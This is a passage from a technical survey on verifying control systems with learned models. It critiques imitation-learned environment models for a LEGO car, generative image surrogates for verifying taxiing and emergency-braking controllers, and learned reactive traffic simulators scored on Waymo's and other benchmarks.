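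More starts may be necessary than expected, because the 2022 network outputs a single next reading and its runs therefore differ mostly because their starts differ. Even if a model can produce endless different runs, running it longer does not reduce its errors. If a wheel slips about once a minute, three seconds of recordings have about a 5% chance of including a slip. A model trained on recordings without a slip is unlikely to simulate one, so 10,000 successful simulated runs would not show whether the controller can handle slipping.

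The short runs could also have hidden compounding error, so the researchers made them ten times longer and saw no errors accumulate. This is plausible for a controller that keeps steering back towards the centre, which also corrects the model's errors. The result would be less reassuring for a version that barely stabilises the car.

### Longer runs and a second system

*Virtual Environment Model Generation for CPS Goal Verification using Imitation Learning* (Shin, Shin and Bae, 2024), the journal version, fixes several of these problems. It covers two driving-assistance systems on the LEGO car, a lane-keeping system and an adaptive cruise control that uses an ultrasonic distance sensor to stay 200 mm behind a moving car. Each system has three versions, with 50 field tests per version. A lane-keeping test lasts about 5 seconds and a cruise-control test about 10, at 20 steps per second, so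 the ten real pairs at the start now make up only about 10% of a lane-keeping run and 5% of a cruise-control run.

The preferred network now outputs a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single reading, and the simulator draws the next reading from the corresponding normal distribution, so the same start can lead to many different runs. For each version, the researchers used 20 logs for training, 20 to choose among the trained networks and 10 for the final test, and repeated this with five splits. They compared 18 combinations of training method, network type and selection rule. The training method mattered most, and combining behaviour cloning with adversarial imitation worked best for both systems.

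The results are also easier to interpret because they are in millimetres. For lane keeping, the safety measure is the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane. For cruise control, it depends on how the gap to the car in front compares with the 200 mm target. The table gives the average difference between simulated and real results:

| Environment model | Lane keeping | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
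| Random | 6.04 mm | 86.07 mm |
| Polynomial regression | 2.37 mm | 28.34 mm |
| Random forest | 1.66 mm | 18.77 mm |
| ENVI | 1.19 mm | 10.49 mm |

The two regression methods in the middle learn to predict the next reading from the same data, so they are much stronger baselines than a random environment. ENVI's error was 29% lower than the random forest's for lane keeping and 44% lower for cruise control. With a single training log, ENVI scored about as well as the regression methods with 20.

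Shin and colleagues consider an average error of about 10 mm acceptably small given the noise of the distance sensor, but individual errors can exceed the average, so it can't serve as a safety margin. If the specification requires a gap of at least 150 mm and the closest simulated approach is 155 mm, the real car could well have broken the requirement. Engineers could obtain a margin by ranking the errors of the test runs, as in conformal prediction. With ten independent test runs of one version, the probability that a new run's error won't exceed the largest of the ten is at least 10/11, or about 91%. That margin wouldn't automatically apply to another version.

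A more awkward weakness is that the study's main score penalises a simulator heavily for producing results that never occur in reality, but only lightly for leaving out results that do. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simulated results from the real ones, which measures how different the two probability distributions are. Suppose a real car leaves its lane in 5% of runs and the simulated car never does, with everything else in proportion. The score is then ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, where 0 is perfect. With the two distributions exchanged, it would be infinite. The exchanged version is more useful for verification, since a failure missing from the simulation is the error that lets an unsafe controller pass.

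The journal version leaves out the 2022 study's test on controller versions that produced no training data. Its experiments cover only versions with recorded data, and it lists using ENVI across successive versions of a controller as future work.

### Which versions to record

Shin's thesis does test models on unrecorded versions. For each of the two driving-assistance systems, Shin took five settings, trained models on every selection of one to four of them, and tested each model on the settings left out. ENVI generally scored better than the regression methods. Its scores improved when the logs came from more settings and when the new setting was close to a recorded one. They were also significantly better for settings between recorded ones than for settings outside the recorded range.

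The three findings overlap, because when four of the five settings are recorded, the fifth always has a recorded neighbour and is more likely to have one on each side. The advice to record widely spaced settings and test only between them is still sound.

Logs from a single setting are ambiguous in the same way as the identical recordings from the two plants. If the 30° version moves the car 3 mm back towards the centre at each step, its logs also fit a model in which the road pulls the car back and the steering has no effect. Recordings of the 10° and 50° versions rule that model out.

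*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (2022) calls this problem selection bias and gives a similar pair of models that recorded data cannot distinguish. It trains the model on the kinds of data that deliberately different controllers would produce, which it approximates using the recordings and the model itself. This can make better use of unusual actions in the logs, but it can't reveal the effects of actions that the logs don't contain.

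The bounds by Xu and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. Adversarial imitation shrinks the term for the model's error but not the term for the gap g between controllers. In the LEGO study, the 20° version chooses an angle that the recorded versions never chose at almost every reading, so the gap is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The model's accuracy for the 20° version depends on the network interpolating well between 10° and 30°, which is reasonable to expect if the car responds smoothly to steering. This reasoning does not extend beyond 50°, where the wheels might start to slide.

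Even within the range, the recorded versions cover only a narrow set of situations because they all steer back towards the centre by a fixed angle. A version that steers away from the centre because of a programming error, or one that waits until the car is well off centre before reacting, would produce combinations of readings and actions that appear in none of the logs. Engineers could widen the coverage by adding small random changes to the steering angle during recording, as they would add a test signal when identifying a plant.

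### The saving and its limits

If engineers keep the controller separate, they can change 30° to 20° in the program and rerun the simulation without retraining anything. In Shin's thesis, field tests of a toy car with both assistance systems on took about 100 hours for 125 configurations with 50 runs each, or 48 minutes per configuration. The configurations combine five steering controllers, five speed controllers and five speeds of the car in front. If logs from nine of the 25 controller combinations were enough to judge the other 16, engineers would save almost 13 hours for each speed of the car in front.

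Those runs also show that one controller can be part of another's environment. When the researchers made the speed controller react more strongly, the car generally swung more from side to side, even though the steering controller was the same. A learned environment for the steering controller includes whatever speed controller was running during the recordings. If another team updates the speed controller, the steering team's model is out of date, as the brake model was after its pressure controller changed.

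## Replacing the camera with a learned image model: taxiing and emergency braking

The LEGO car's sensors return one number per reading, so ENVI's network could learn the sensor and the car's motion together. With a camera, which returns a whole picture, the hardest part of the environment to model is the sensing function h, which turns the state and the scene into an observation. Engineers have good equations for how an aircraft rolls along a runway but none for the pictures its camera will record there. Nobody can write down, for example, which sets of pixels count as a runway seen from 3 metres left of the centreline. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) kept the equations and the controller and used a learned model only to generate the pictures. Researchers now call such a model a perception surrogate.

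### From 128 pixels to four numbers

The aircraft in the study, a Cessna 208B, taxis at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Its state consists of its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. Once a second, a neural network estimates both from the picture, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂,

where p̂ and θ̂ are the estimates, in metres and degrees. An aircraft that appears to be 5 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead therefore steers back by 3.7°. The network and the rule together form the controller.

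The software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which still gives the network 128 inputs. Closed-loop verifiers usually divide the range of every input into intervals and check each combination. With only two intervals per pixel there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, most of which look nothing like a runway. Katz and colleagues reduce the 128 inputs to four:

1. They collect 10,000 pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, at random positions and headings along one 200-metre stretch of runway.
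2. They train a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator draws a picture from p, θ and two extra numbers, called latents, and learns from a discriminator's scores, as in ENVI's adversarial training. The latents vary at random during training. They account for differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
3. They train a smaller, simpler network to copy the generator's pictures, because their verification tool cannot handle the original architecture.
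4. They connect the small generator to the controller. The joined network takes p, θ and the two latents and returns the estimates that set the steering angle, so the verifier never has to describe a set of pictures.

The third step could easily have made the proof too narrow. When Katz and colleagues trained the small network directly as a GAN, it generated only images of the gaps between the dashes. A proof based on that network would not have covered what happens when the aircraft sees a dash.

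### Following the aircraft from cell to cell

The verifier divides positions within 11 m of the centreline and headings within 30° into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, it computes bounds on the steering angle that hold for every state in the cell and every value of the latents. It then uses these bounds in the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could enter next. The verifier can follow these transitions between cells forwards or backwards to cover all runs of the surrogate system, of any length.

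The runway extends 10 m to each side of its centre. Katz and colleagues prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error of at most 10°, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

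In these proofs, the latents can change freely at every step, so dashes may appear and vanish in any order, whereas a real aircraft passes them in a regular pattern. As with Chen and colleagues' bound on drivers, this extra freedom only makes the analysis more pessimistic.

The range of the latents is harder to justify. In early results, the generator often produced flawed images when a latent was near the end of its range, so Katz and colleagues cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This removes 36% of the latent combinations used in training. The flawed images were probably unrealistic, but a latent has no physical unit, so nobody can tell which runway conditions the cut excludes.

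To measure how well the generator covers the training images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator can produce at the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one white pixel black. The generator's recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance, and narrowing the latent range barely lowered it. However, recall on the training images doesn't show how well the generator covers other runways or weather, and two images a small distance apart can still lead to different steering commands.

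### What rounding to cells costs

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) shows that this method makes the reachable set much larger than necessary. One reason is that the method bounds the steering command first and then combines it with the state as if the two were unrelated. As in the one-variable loop, the analysis then ignores that the commands oppose the deviation. Cai and colleagues preserve the relation between command and state by analysing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as one function.

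The other loss comes from rounding. After every step, the verifier replaces the reachable set with all the cells that the set touches, even barely. Cai and colleagues therefore analyse two or three steps as one large network before rounding. For the taxiing aircraft, analysing two steps at a time leaves 240 reachable cells in the final set, compared with 661 for the original method. It takes about 3,950 machine-hours, compared with 51 for one step at a time.

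Rounding weakens the verification results more when the controller acts more often, because the verifier also rounds more often. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) verifies the taxiing system at several control rates. Its method could prove 90% of the cells safe at one command per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred, although more frequent control normally improves performance.

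They then treated the steering as continuous, replacing the joined network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. This raised the share to 84%. But they estimated the margins from samples, and verification tools could neither confirm nor refute them in about 80% of the cells. In a few of the others, the tools found errors that exceeded the margin by about 5%. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the share to 83% and still left most of the margins unconfirmed, so the 83% figure isn't proven.

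### A car that brakes for an obstacle

In Cai and colleagues' second case, a car must stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The state is the car's distance from the vehicle, up to 60 m, and its speed, up to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second network sets the brakes using that estimate and the exact speed. A GAN generates the image from the true distance and four latent variables.

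The verifier uses 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Analysing one step at a time, it could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s. Such a car moves at most 1.5 cm in one step of 0.05 seconds, but part of the reachable set crosses into the next cell, and the verifier then includes that whole cell. This rounding also restores the speed that the car has just lost. After about a hundred steps, or five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle.

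Analysing two steps at a time proves 384 cells safe, and analysing three at a time proves 2,669 safe. Simulation finds failures in 3,463 other cells, which leaves 3,868 undecided. The undecided share falls from 38.7% to 7.4% with ten commands a second instead of twenty, and to 3.5% with five. The car brakes slightly worse at the lower rates, so choosing the rate that is easiest to verify would produce a worse controller.

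### Deciding every cell

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, resolve all 10,000 cells at the full rate of twenty commands a second, using the same GAN. They apply five analyses in order, and each one only handles what the earlier ones left open:

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents in each cell. If any run crashes, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
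2. Forward analysis encloses the possible pictures, commands and next states at every step. It proves a cell safe if the car must have stopped before it could reach the obstacle.
3. Adaptive refinement divides an undecided cell into smaller pieces, since the bounds are tighter on small sets. It must prove every piece safe.
4. Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one function, as Cai and colleagues do, to preserve the connections between them.
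5. Backward analysis starts from the crash and computes a set containing every state that could lead to it in the time remaining. If the forward set at some intermediate step doesn't overlap this set, the car is safe.

The last analysis helps because the forward bounds become looser over a run of up to 238 steps. By meeting the forward set partway, the verifier avoids having to carry it to the end. Backward analysis decided more cells than any other method. The table also includes the results for a colour version with a new image model:

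| Analysis | Cells decided, greyscale | Cells decided, colour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis (safe) | 2,208 | 305 |
| Adaptive refinement and tighter bounds (safe) | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis (safe) | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis (safe) | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

The greyscale totals are 6,536 safe cells and 3,464 unsafe ones. The run took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left unresolved. The bounds were computed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds account for every rounding error in the software.

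### How many cells depend on the pictures?

In most grid cells, the car's physics determines the outcome regardless of what the camera shows. According to the constants Akinwande and colleagues list, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. From 30 m/s, it needs about 57 m to stop even with full braking from the start. Applying the same calculation to each cell shows that about 3,300 cells contain states from which no controller could prevent a crash, and that in about 3,800 others the car stops in time even if the controller never brakes.

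The pictures can therefore change the verdict in only about 2,900 of the 10,000 cells. Akinwande and colleagues prove about 2,760 of these safe and find failures in about 150. This is a good result for the controller, but less sweeping than the full count suggests. The earlier method lost a lot of precision, since Cai and colleagues proved only 2,669 cells safe, fewer than the number that need no braking at all.

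The specification is also easy to satisfy without a camera. A controller that ignored the images and always braked fully would be safe in roughly 6,700 cells, slightly more than the real controller. The revised version of *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds the requirement that the car stop no more than 3.5 m from the vehicle ahead, so braking too early counts as a failure.

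### A latent that measures the height of the sun

The greyscale result covers very little variation in the pictures. Cai and colleagues trained their GAN with latents from a standard normal distribution but verified it only for latents within ±0.01. All four latents fall in that range in about one of every 250 million random draws. For a given distance, the verified surrogate therefore produces almost the same picture every time. Akinwande and colleagues use the same range for the greyscale version, so their complete result does not show how the controller performs when the light changes.

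The colour version replaces the GAN with a world model whose only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. A proof over that range covers every altitude the model can represent. The state determines the shapes in the picture. The altitude then rescales and shifts the values in each channel of the network's last layers, which changes the scene's appearance while largely preserving the shapes. Standard verifiers can bound all of the model's operations.

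The driving simulator CARLA records the state and the sun's altitude with every picture, so the model can learn to reproduce each picture from those numbers without a discriminator. Akinwande and colleagues collected 13,056 pictures from 240 runs, each with the sun at a different altitude. The model has fewer than 29,000 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

With this model, they decide over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. Of the 1,825 undecided cells, 1,822 were still waiting for analysis. They estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, because the last fifth of the greyscale cells took most of the time.

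However, Akinwande and colleagues also had to change the controller. They replaced the colour benchmark's perception network with a convolutional network they trained themselves, because the original uses attention, the mechanism in transformer models, for which verifiers still compute only loose bounds. In a test with a limit of 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the convolutional network, which the proof covers, had an average error of 0.38 m in reading distances, more than twice the attention network's 0.17 m.

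### Comparing the pictures

Akinwande and colleagues compared image models on frames they had not used to train their own models. Pixel error is the root mean square difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity measures whether the shapes match, and equals 1 for identical pictures.

| Case | Image model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Large GAN, Katz and colleagues | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
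| Taxiing | Small copy, Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN, Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN, Cai and colleagues | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
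| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is convincing because the world models matched the test frames better than the small copy did, even though the GAN behind the copy was trained on those frames. The braking comparison is less fair. Cai and colleagues did not publish their training pictures, so the test frames may show a different scene or lighting from what their GANs learned. The colour world model also received the sun's altitude for each frame, while the GANs' latents stayed at the middle of their range.

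Both measures compare each frame with a single generated image, so they don't show whether the full set of generated images covers the variation in the real ones. A proof needs that coverage, which Katz and colleagues' recall metric is meant to measure. The only braking benchmark that anyone has fully decided uses the greyscale GAN, which has the lowest structural similarity in the table.

### Removing the latents

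Geng and colleagues instead remove the latents altogether. Their world model produces exactly one image for each state, so uncertainty about the image comes only from uncertainty about the state. They argue that latents serve to vary a GAN's output, whereas verification needs the one image that corresponds to a given state. A latent also has no physical meaning, so its range is arbitrary, and a wide range can make the reachable sets grow very large.

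The tests use standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging a pendulum upright and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). The revised version adds emergency braking. Across four benchmarks, the reachable sets are 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN, given the same starting states and verifier. The simulated runs are also closer to the original ones.

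This comparison changes two things at once, because Geng and colleagues' model is trained to reproduce recorded pictures, while the GAN is trained to fool a discriminator. Akinwande and colleagues' world models are also trained to reproduce pictures, and they match test frames better than GANs do, even though they have a latent. So the GAN's inaccuracy may come largely from how it is trained. The latent affects the size of the reachable sets however the model is trained, because any latent with a nonzero range adds pictures that the verifier has to enclose.

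Even without latents, most of the excess size of the reachable sets comes from bounding the image model and the controller. Geng and colleagues found that these bounds account for 83% to 96% of the excess on average when the starting region is a tenth as wide as the full range in each dimension. The equations of motion account for the rest.

### Fitting the pictures to the controller

Geng and colleagues also use the controller to train the image model. Let I be the recorded picture at some state, Î the drawn one and C the controller. Training minimises

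picture error + λ · |C(Î) − C(I)|²,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises drawn pictures that lead to a different command from the recorded ones. In the revised version, the controller also determines which pixels count most in the picture error.

On MountainCar, the second term reduces the trajectory error from 3.05% to 0.07%. The gain was smaller in the first version of the paper, which reported a distance that 95% of runs should stay within. The term reduced that distance from 0.029 to 0.022 on MountainCar and from 0.111 to 0.093 on CartPole. The GAN's distance on CartPole was 1.472, so most of the improvement over the GAN came before Geng and colleagues added the term.

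Geng and colleagues report that if λ is too large, the model fits the given controller instead of the camera. Suppose that in a recorded picture the lower edge of the car ahead is at height 10 and the car is 6 pixels wide, and that the controller brakes according to the sum, 16. A model that draws the edge at 8 and the car 8 pixels wide produces the same command, but a new controller that uses only the width would brake as if the car were closer than it is. The same problem arose with the two plants that had identical recordings.

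Akinwande and colleagues never tune their image model to the controller, so they could connect three different perception networks to the same colour model and compare them. The model still depends on the controller in one respect, because its training frames come from runs driven by that controller. It takes distance and speed as inputs, although speed should have little effect on a single image. If the braking controller makes certain speeds common at certain distances, the model could learn to change the image when only the speed changes. Starting the runs from a wide range of distances and speeds reduces this risk.

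The better approach depends on what the designers want to do. To verify one finished controller, they need the right commands more than the right pixels, and the extra term targets the commands directly. If they change the controller, they can refit a small image model in minutes, as long as they still have the recorded pictures. Refitting adds little to the total computing time, because the verification takes far longer and they have to repeat it in either case.

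Comparing controllers is more of a problem, because if each version has its own image model, a difference between two verification results could come from the models. The designers also lose an independent check. When a model is trained only on images, they can test whether it is good enough by comparing the controller's commands on generated and recorded frames. Once training has minimised that difference, they need new images for the test, and even a good result applies only to that controller. For controllers that change often, a sensible compromise would be to keep one model trained only on images for comparisons and tune a second to the controller for the final verification.

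### Real variation or unnecessary slack

Whether latents help or harm depends on whether pictures taken in the same state really differ. In the earlier loop x⁺ = 0.5x + noise, with noise of at most 0.1, x approaches a bound of 0.2. Suppose the controller instead reads x from a picture, and the light can shift its reading by up to 0.1. The command becomes −1.2 times the shifted reading, which can shift x by up to 0.06 more at each step and raises the bound to 0.32. The correct bound is 0.32 if the light really changes and 0.2 if it never does, in which case 0.32 is looser than necessary.

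Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state alone. They are right to remove the latent variables for the simple simulated exercises, where the software draws the same picture every time the pendulum is at a given angle. But a real road looks different at noon and at dusk, so a model with one picture per state leaves out conditions the controller will meet. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with large changes in lighting and cluttered backgrounds.

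GANs whose latents have no physical meaning are the least satisfactory option for verification. A wide latent range can add pictures that no camera would record, and a range as narrow as ±0.01 covers almost nothing. A physical latent gives the range a meaning, but Akinwande and colleagues have tried only one in the braking case, the sun's altitude, which doesn't cover rain, a dirty lens or a vehicle of another colour. Each further latent would add a dimension for the verifier to bound, and Akinwande and colleagues haven't shown how many their method can handle.

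### From the image model to the camera

None of these papers provides a formal bound on the difference between the image model and a real camera. All of them train on simulated images, so their fidelity measurements compare the image model with a simulator rather than a real camera. Cai and colleagues say that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues list the missing guarantee as a limitation.

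In the first version of their paper, Geng and colleagues partly provide one. They run the original system and the surrogate from the same random starts, record the largest difference in each run and use conformal prediction to find a margin that should hold for 95% of new runs. Adding the margin to the reachable set lowers the share of successful starting cells that the method can confirm from 96% to 94% on MountainCar, from 93% to 65% on the pendulum and from 85% to 13% on CartPole, where small errors grow quickly.

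*New preprint*, an announcement from the researchers' Safe Autonomous Systems laboratory at the University of Florida, says this transfers guarantees to the real image-based system. But that system is itself a simulation with its own drawn images. The 95% is also an average over all starting points. If these are spread evenly across CartPole's 3,600 cells, every run from 180 of the cells could exceed the margin without contradicting the guarantee. The revised version drops the claim and leaves the transfer to future work.

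A stronger guarantee would need the verified set to contain the real pictures, just as reachset conformance requires a plant model to enclose the real outputs. One could verify the controller for every picture within an allowance for error around each generated picture. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their generator with pixel noise in this way. But the pixel error of 0.118 for the colour braking model corresponds to a distance of about 6.5 in Katz and colleagues' units, and an allowance that large would include pictures with 14 of the 1,024 pixels changed from black to white. A distant car may occupy no more pixels than that, so the allowance could erase the obstacle, in which case no controller would pass verification.

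Other methods don't use a learned image model. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) use geometric transformations to calculate how the image changes with the state. Their reachable sets provably include every effect of those transformations, but the proof doesn't cover changes in the real scene that the transformations leave out.

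*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead bounds the error in the perception network's estimates, with a separate statistical bound for each region of the state space. The verifier then needs only the state and the possible error, and engineers could measure those errors with a real camera. But the learned part now includes the perception network, which the designers chose, so they have to measure its errors again whenever they retrain it.

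## Simulated traffic that reacts to the car under test

In the taxiing and braking cases, nothing in the scene responded to the controller. The runway didn't move and the vehicle ahead was parked, so a picture taken from a given position was valid for any controller that reached it. Other drivers respond to the car, so engineers can't record traffic once and replay it for every new controller.

Suppose a recording shows the test car in the right lane at 12 m/s and a second car in the left lane, 15 m behind the test car's rear bumper, at 15 m/s. The test car stayed in its lane, so the second car kept a steady speed and overtook it. Engineers then replay the recording against a new controller that moves into the left lane at once and stays at 12 m/s. The replayed second car closes the gap at 3 m/s and hits the test car after 5 seconds. A real driver who took one second to notice and then braked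 at only 1 m/s² would have matched the test car's speed after closing 7.5 m of the gap, so the replay shows a crash that gentle braking would have prevented.

Replay can also hide a crash. If the recorded driver merged and the car behind made room, the replayed car makes the same room for every controller, even one that gives no sign of merging until the last moment.

The usual alternative to replaying recorded traffic is to move the other cars by a rule. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets each car's acceleration from its own speed and from the distance and speed of the car ahead. nuPlan, a driving-software benchmark built from recorded drives, offers both. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's IDM cars follow the centre of their lanes, while pedestrians and cyclists never react because their behaviour is too hard to model. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*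 (2023), Montali, Lambert and colleagues argue that replay makes people look far too aggressive and that IDM makes them too accommodating. Their challenge invites researchers to learn models whose behaviour falls between the two.

### Two halves that share only the past

Entrants in the challenge receive a map and about one second of recorded movement for up to 128 road users. Their models must continue the scene for 8 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. They do this 32 times because the same starting scene can develop in many ways.

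Write a for the test car's position at the next step, e for the positions of everyone else, and "past" for the map and all positions so far. Every entry must have the form

p(a, e | past) = π(a | past) · q(e | past).

Here π is the test car's controller and q is the environment model. Each may use everything that has already happened, but not the other's next move. According to the current rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, this restriction should make it possible to connect q to new releases of the car's driving software.

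A model that samples all road users' movements jointly breaks this rule. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap, and each goes first in half of the recordings. A joint model learns two outcomes, (go, wait) and (wait, go), and never simulates a crash. If a controller that always goes then replaces the test car's half of each sample, the other car also goes in half of the samples, and the two collide. The other car's move was safe only because the test car originally waited in the same sample.

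Independent draws have the opposite problem if each car fixes its whole 8-second plan at the start, because both cars then go in a quarter of the runs. The rules therefore require both halves to look at the scene again at every step, so a car that has started to go can stop if it sees the other one moving. Forbidding coordination within a tenth of a second loses little, since human drivers can't react that fast either.

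In 2023 the organisers checked entries by reading the teams' reports. Montali and colleagues concede that the rules were subtle and that some entries, which planned well ahead without using new observations, may be of limited use as simulators. One method, CAD, discarded simulated futures with collisions. This could also remove crashes that the test car caused, which a verifier is looking for.

### Scoring realism

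The score measures how well the 32 simulated futures cover what really happened. It uses measurements such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. For each measurement, the scoring software builds a histogram of the simulated values and finds the share in the same bin as the recorded value, called the likelihood. If the recorded car did not collide and 2 of the 32 futures contain a collision, the collision likelihood is 30/32, or about 0.94. The final score is a weighted average of the likelihoods.

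Even an exact copy of the recording scores less than 1, because the values from all 8 seconds go into the same histogram. In 2023 such a copy scored 0.722. The winning entry, MVTE, scored 0.645, and cars that kept a constant speed and heading scored 0.287.

SMART, which won in 2024, treats driving somewhat like text. It cuts recorded paths into short standard pieces and trains a transformer to predict each road user's next piece. Several leading entries in 2025 build on it and have nearly equal scores. *DecompGAIL* (2025) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7858, RLFTSim at 0.7857 and TrajTok at 0.7852. Waymo revised the metrics that year and added red-light violations, so these scores aren't comparable with those from 2023. *TrajTok* (2025) reports that its model placed second among the entries made during the submission period. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, 2026 has no formal round, but the leaderboard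 is still open. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 under the same evaluation, without the reinforcement learning that SMART-R1 and RLFTSim use for fine-tuning.

Differences this small may mean very little. Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and departures from the road make up half the score. In a sample of 5,000 recorded scenes, 4.2% of the human paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, which Cornelisse attributes mostly to labelling errors. A simulated driver that copied the humans exactly but never collided or left the road would score 0.72, placing it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Some of the differences between the top scores may therefore reflect how well each simulated driver reproduces the labelling errors.

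Pooling the values over time is a more serious flaw for testing controllers. A following driver who brakes two seconds before the test car merges can produce the same speed histogram as one who brakes two seconds after, although only the second driver is reacting to the merge.

### The same models against a different driver

The rules require a form in which q could be paired with another controller, but the score doesn't test such a pairing. Entrants supply the test car's π, and Waymo scores it with the same imitation metrics as the other road users, so both π and q are rewarded for matching the recording. As with the one-variable plant, a model that is accurate under the old controller may be wrong under a new one. A high realism score is therefore evidence of q's accuracy only for controllers that drive much like the recorded driver. Montali and colleagues suggested testing entries with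 separate controllers that the entrants don't control.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *ReactSim-Bench*. They took scenes from nuPlan and used a driving planner to generate new paths for the test car. They then used filtering rules and human reviewers to select paths that were drivable, differed clearly from the recording, and forced at least one other road user to react but left a reasonable way to avoid a crash. Across the 2,636 scenes, the test car takes a different turning, changes lane or changes only its speed. When they replayed the recorded traffic against the new paths, the test car was in a collision in 83% of scenes.

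They then let six learned models control the traffic, first with the model also driving the test car and then with the car on its new path. The collision columns give the average number of road users per scene who hit the test car and were at fault:

| Traffic model | Average distance from the recording | Collisions, model drives the car | Collisions, car on its new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
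| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |

All six models have fewer such collisions than replay, which has 0.983 per scene. But the three that imitate the recordings best have 11 to 15 times as many collisions when another controller drives the car. Their collision rates are then about the same as that of MTR, whose simulated traffic strays three times as far from the recordings. CTG stays closer to the recordings than MTR but has four times as many collisions.

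Zhang and colleagues chose scenes in which somebody has to react, so a typical new controller would cause fewer collisions than occurred in these scenes. The benchmark also can't be used to judge whether the simulated drivers react as people would, because there is no recording of what people would have done. It checks only that the simulated drivers avoid crashes, stay on the road and move in physically possible ways. A simulator in which everyone gave way to the test car could therefore score very well, even though Montali and colleagues object to IDM for much the same behaviour.

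The same kind of model does best at different replanning rates on the two benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models generally react better if they replan more than once a second. On Waymo's benchmark, a model derived from the motion predictor Wayformer scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second and only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. Each new plan adds a little error, and updating the model's view of the scene more often helps mainly when the test car may do something the model didn't predict.

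Other work also finds that more realistic models do not always drive better. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART has the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collides more and completes fewer tasks than drivers trained mainly by practising against copies of themselves, whose realism scores are about 0.725. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that the models with the best prediction accuracy can behave unsafely once they have to react.

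### Seeing a merge and making one

A planner benefits from predicting what other road users will do if the car merges. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposes making this prediction directly by giving a model the car's future path as an extra input. Engineers can train such a model on ordinary recordings, because these contain both the car's path and what everyone else did. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, show why the resulting predictions can be dangerously optimistic.

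In the merge example, suppose that the follower had already begun to leave room in 30% of recordings, and that the human driver merged in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the others. Among the recorded merges, the follower had begun to leave room in 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. A model that treats the merge as evidence that the follower had left room will predict room with 79% probability. But a controller that merges regardless of what the follower does will find room only 30% of the time. In the other 70%, the follower can start to brake only after the car has begun to move over.

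The difference is easy to see in the factorised form. Let π_h be the rule that the recorded human driver followed, and let ∏ stand for multiplying over all the steps. For a given path a of the test car, the others' movements e have the probabilities

path observed: p(e | a) ∝ ∏ π_h(a_t | past) · q(e_t | past)

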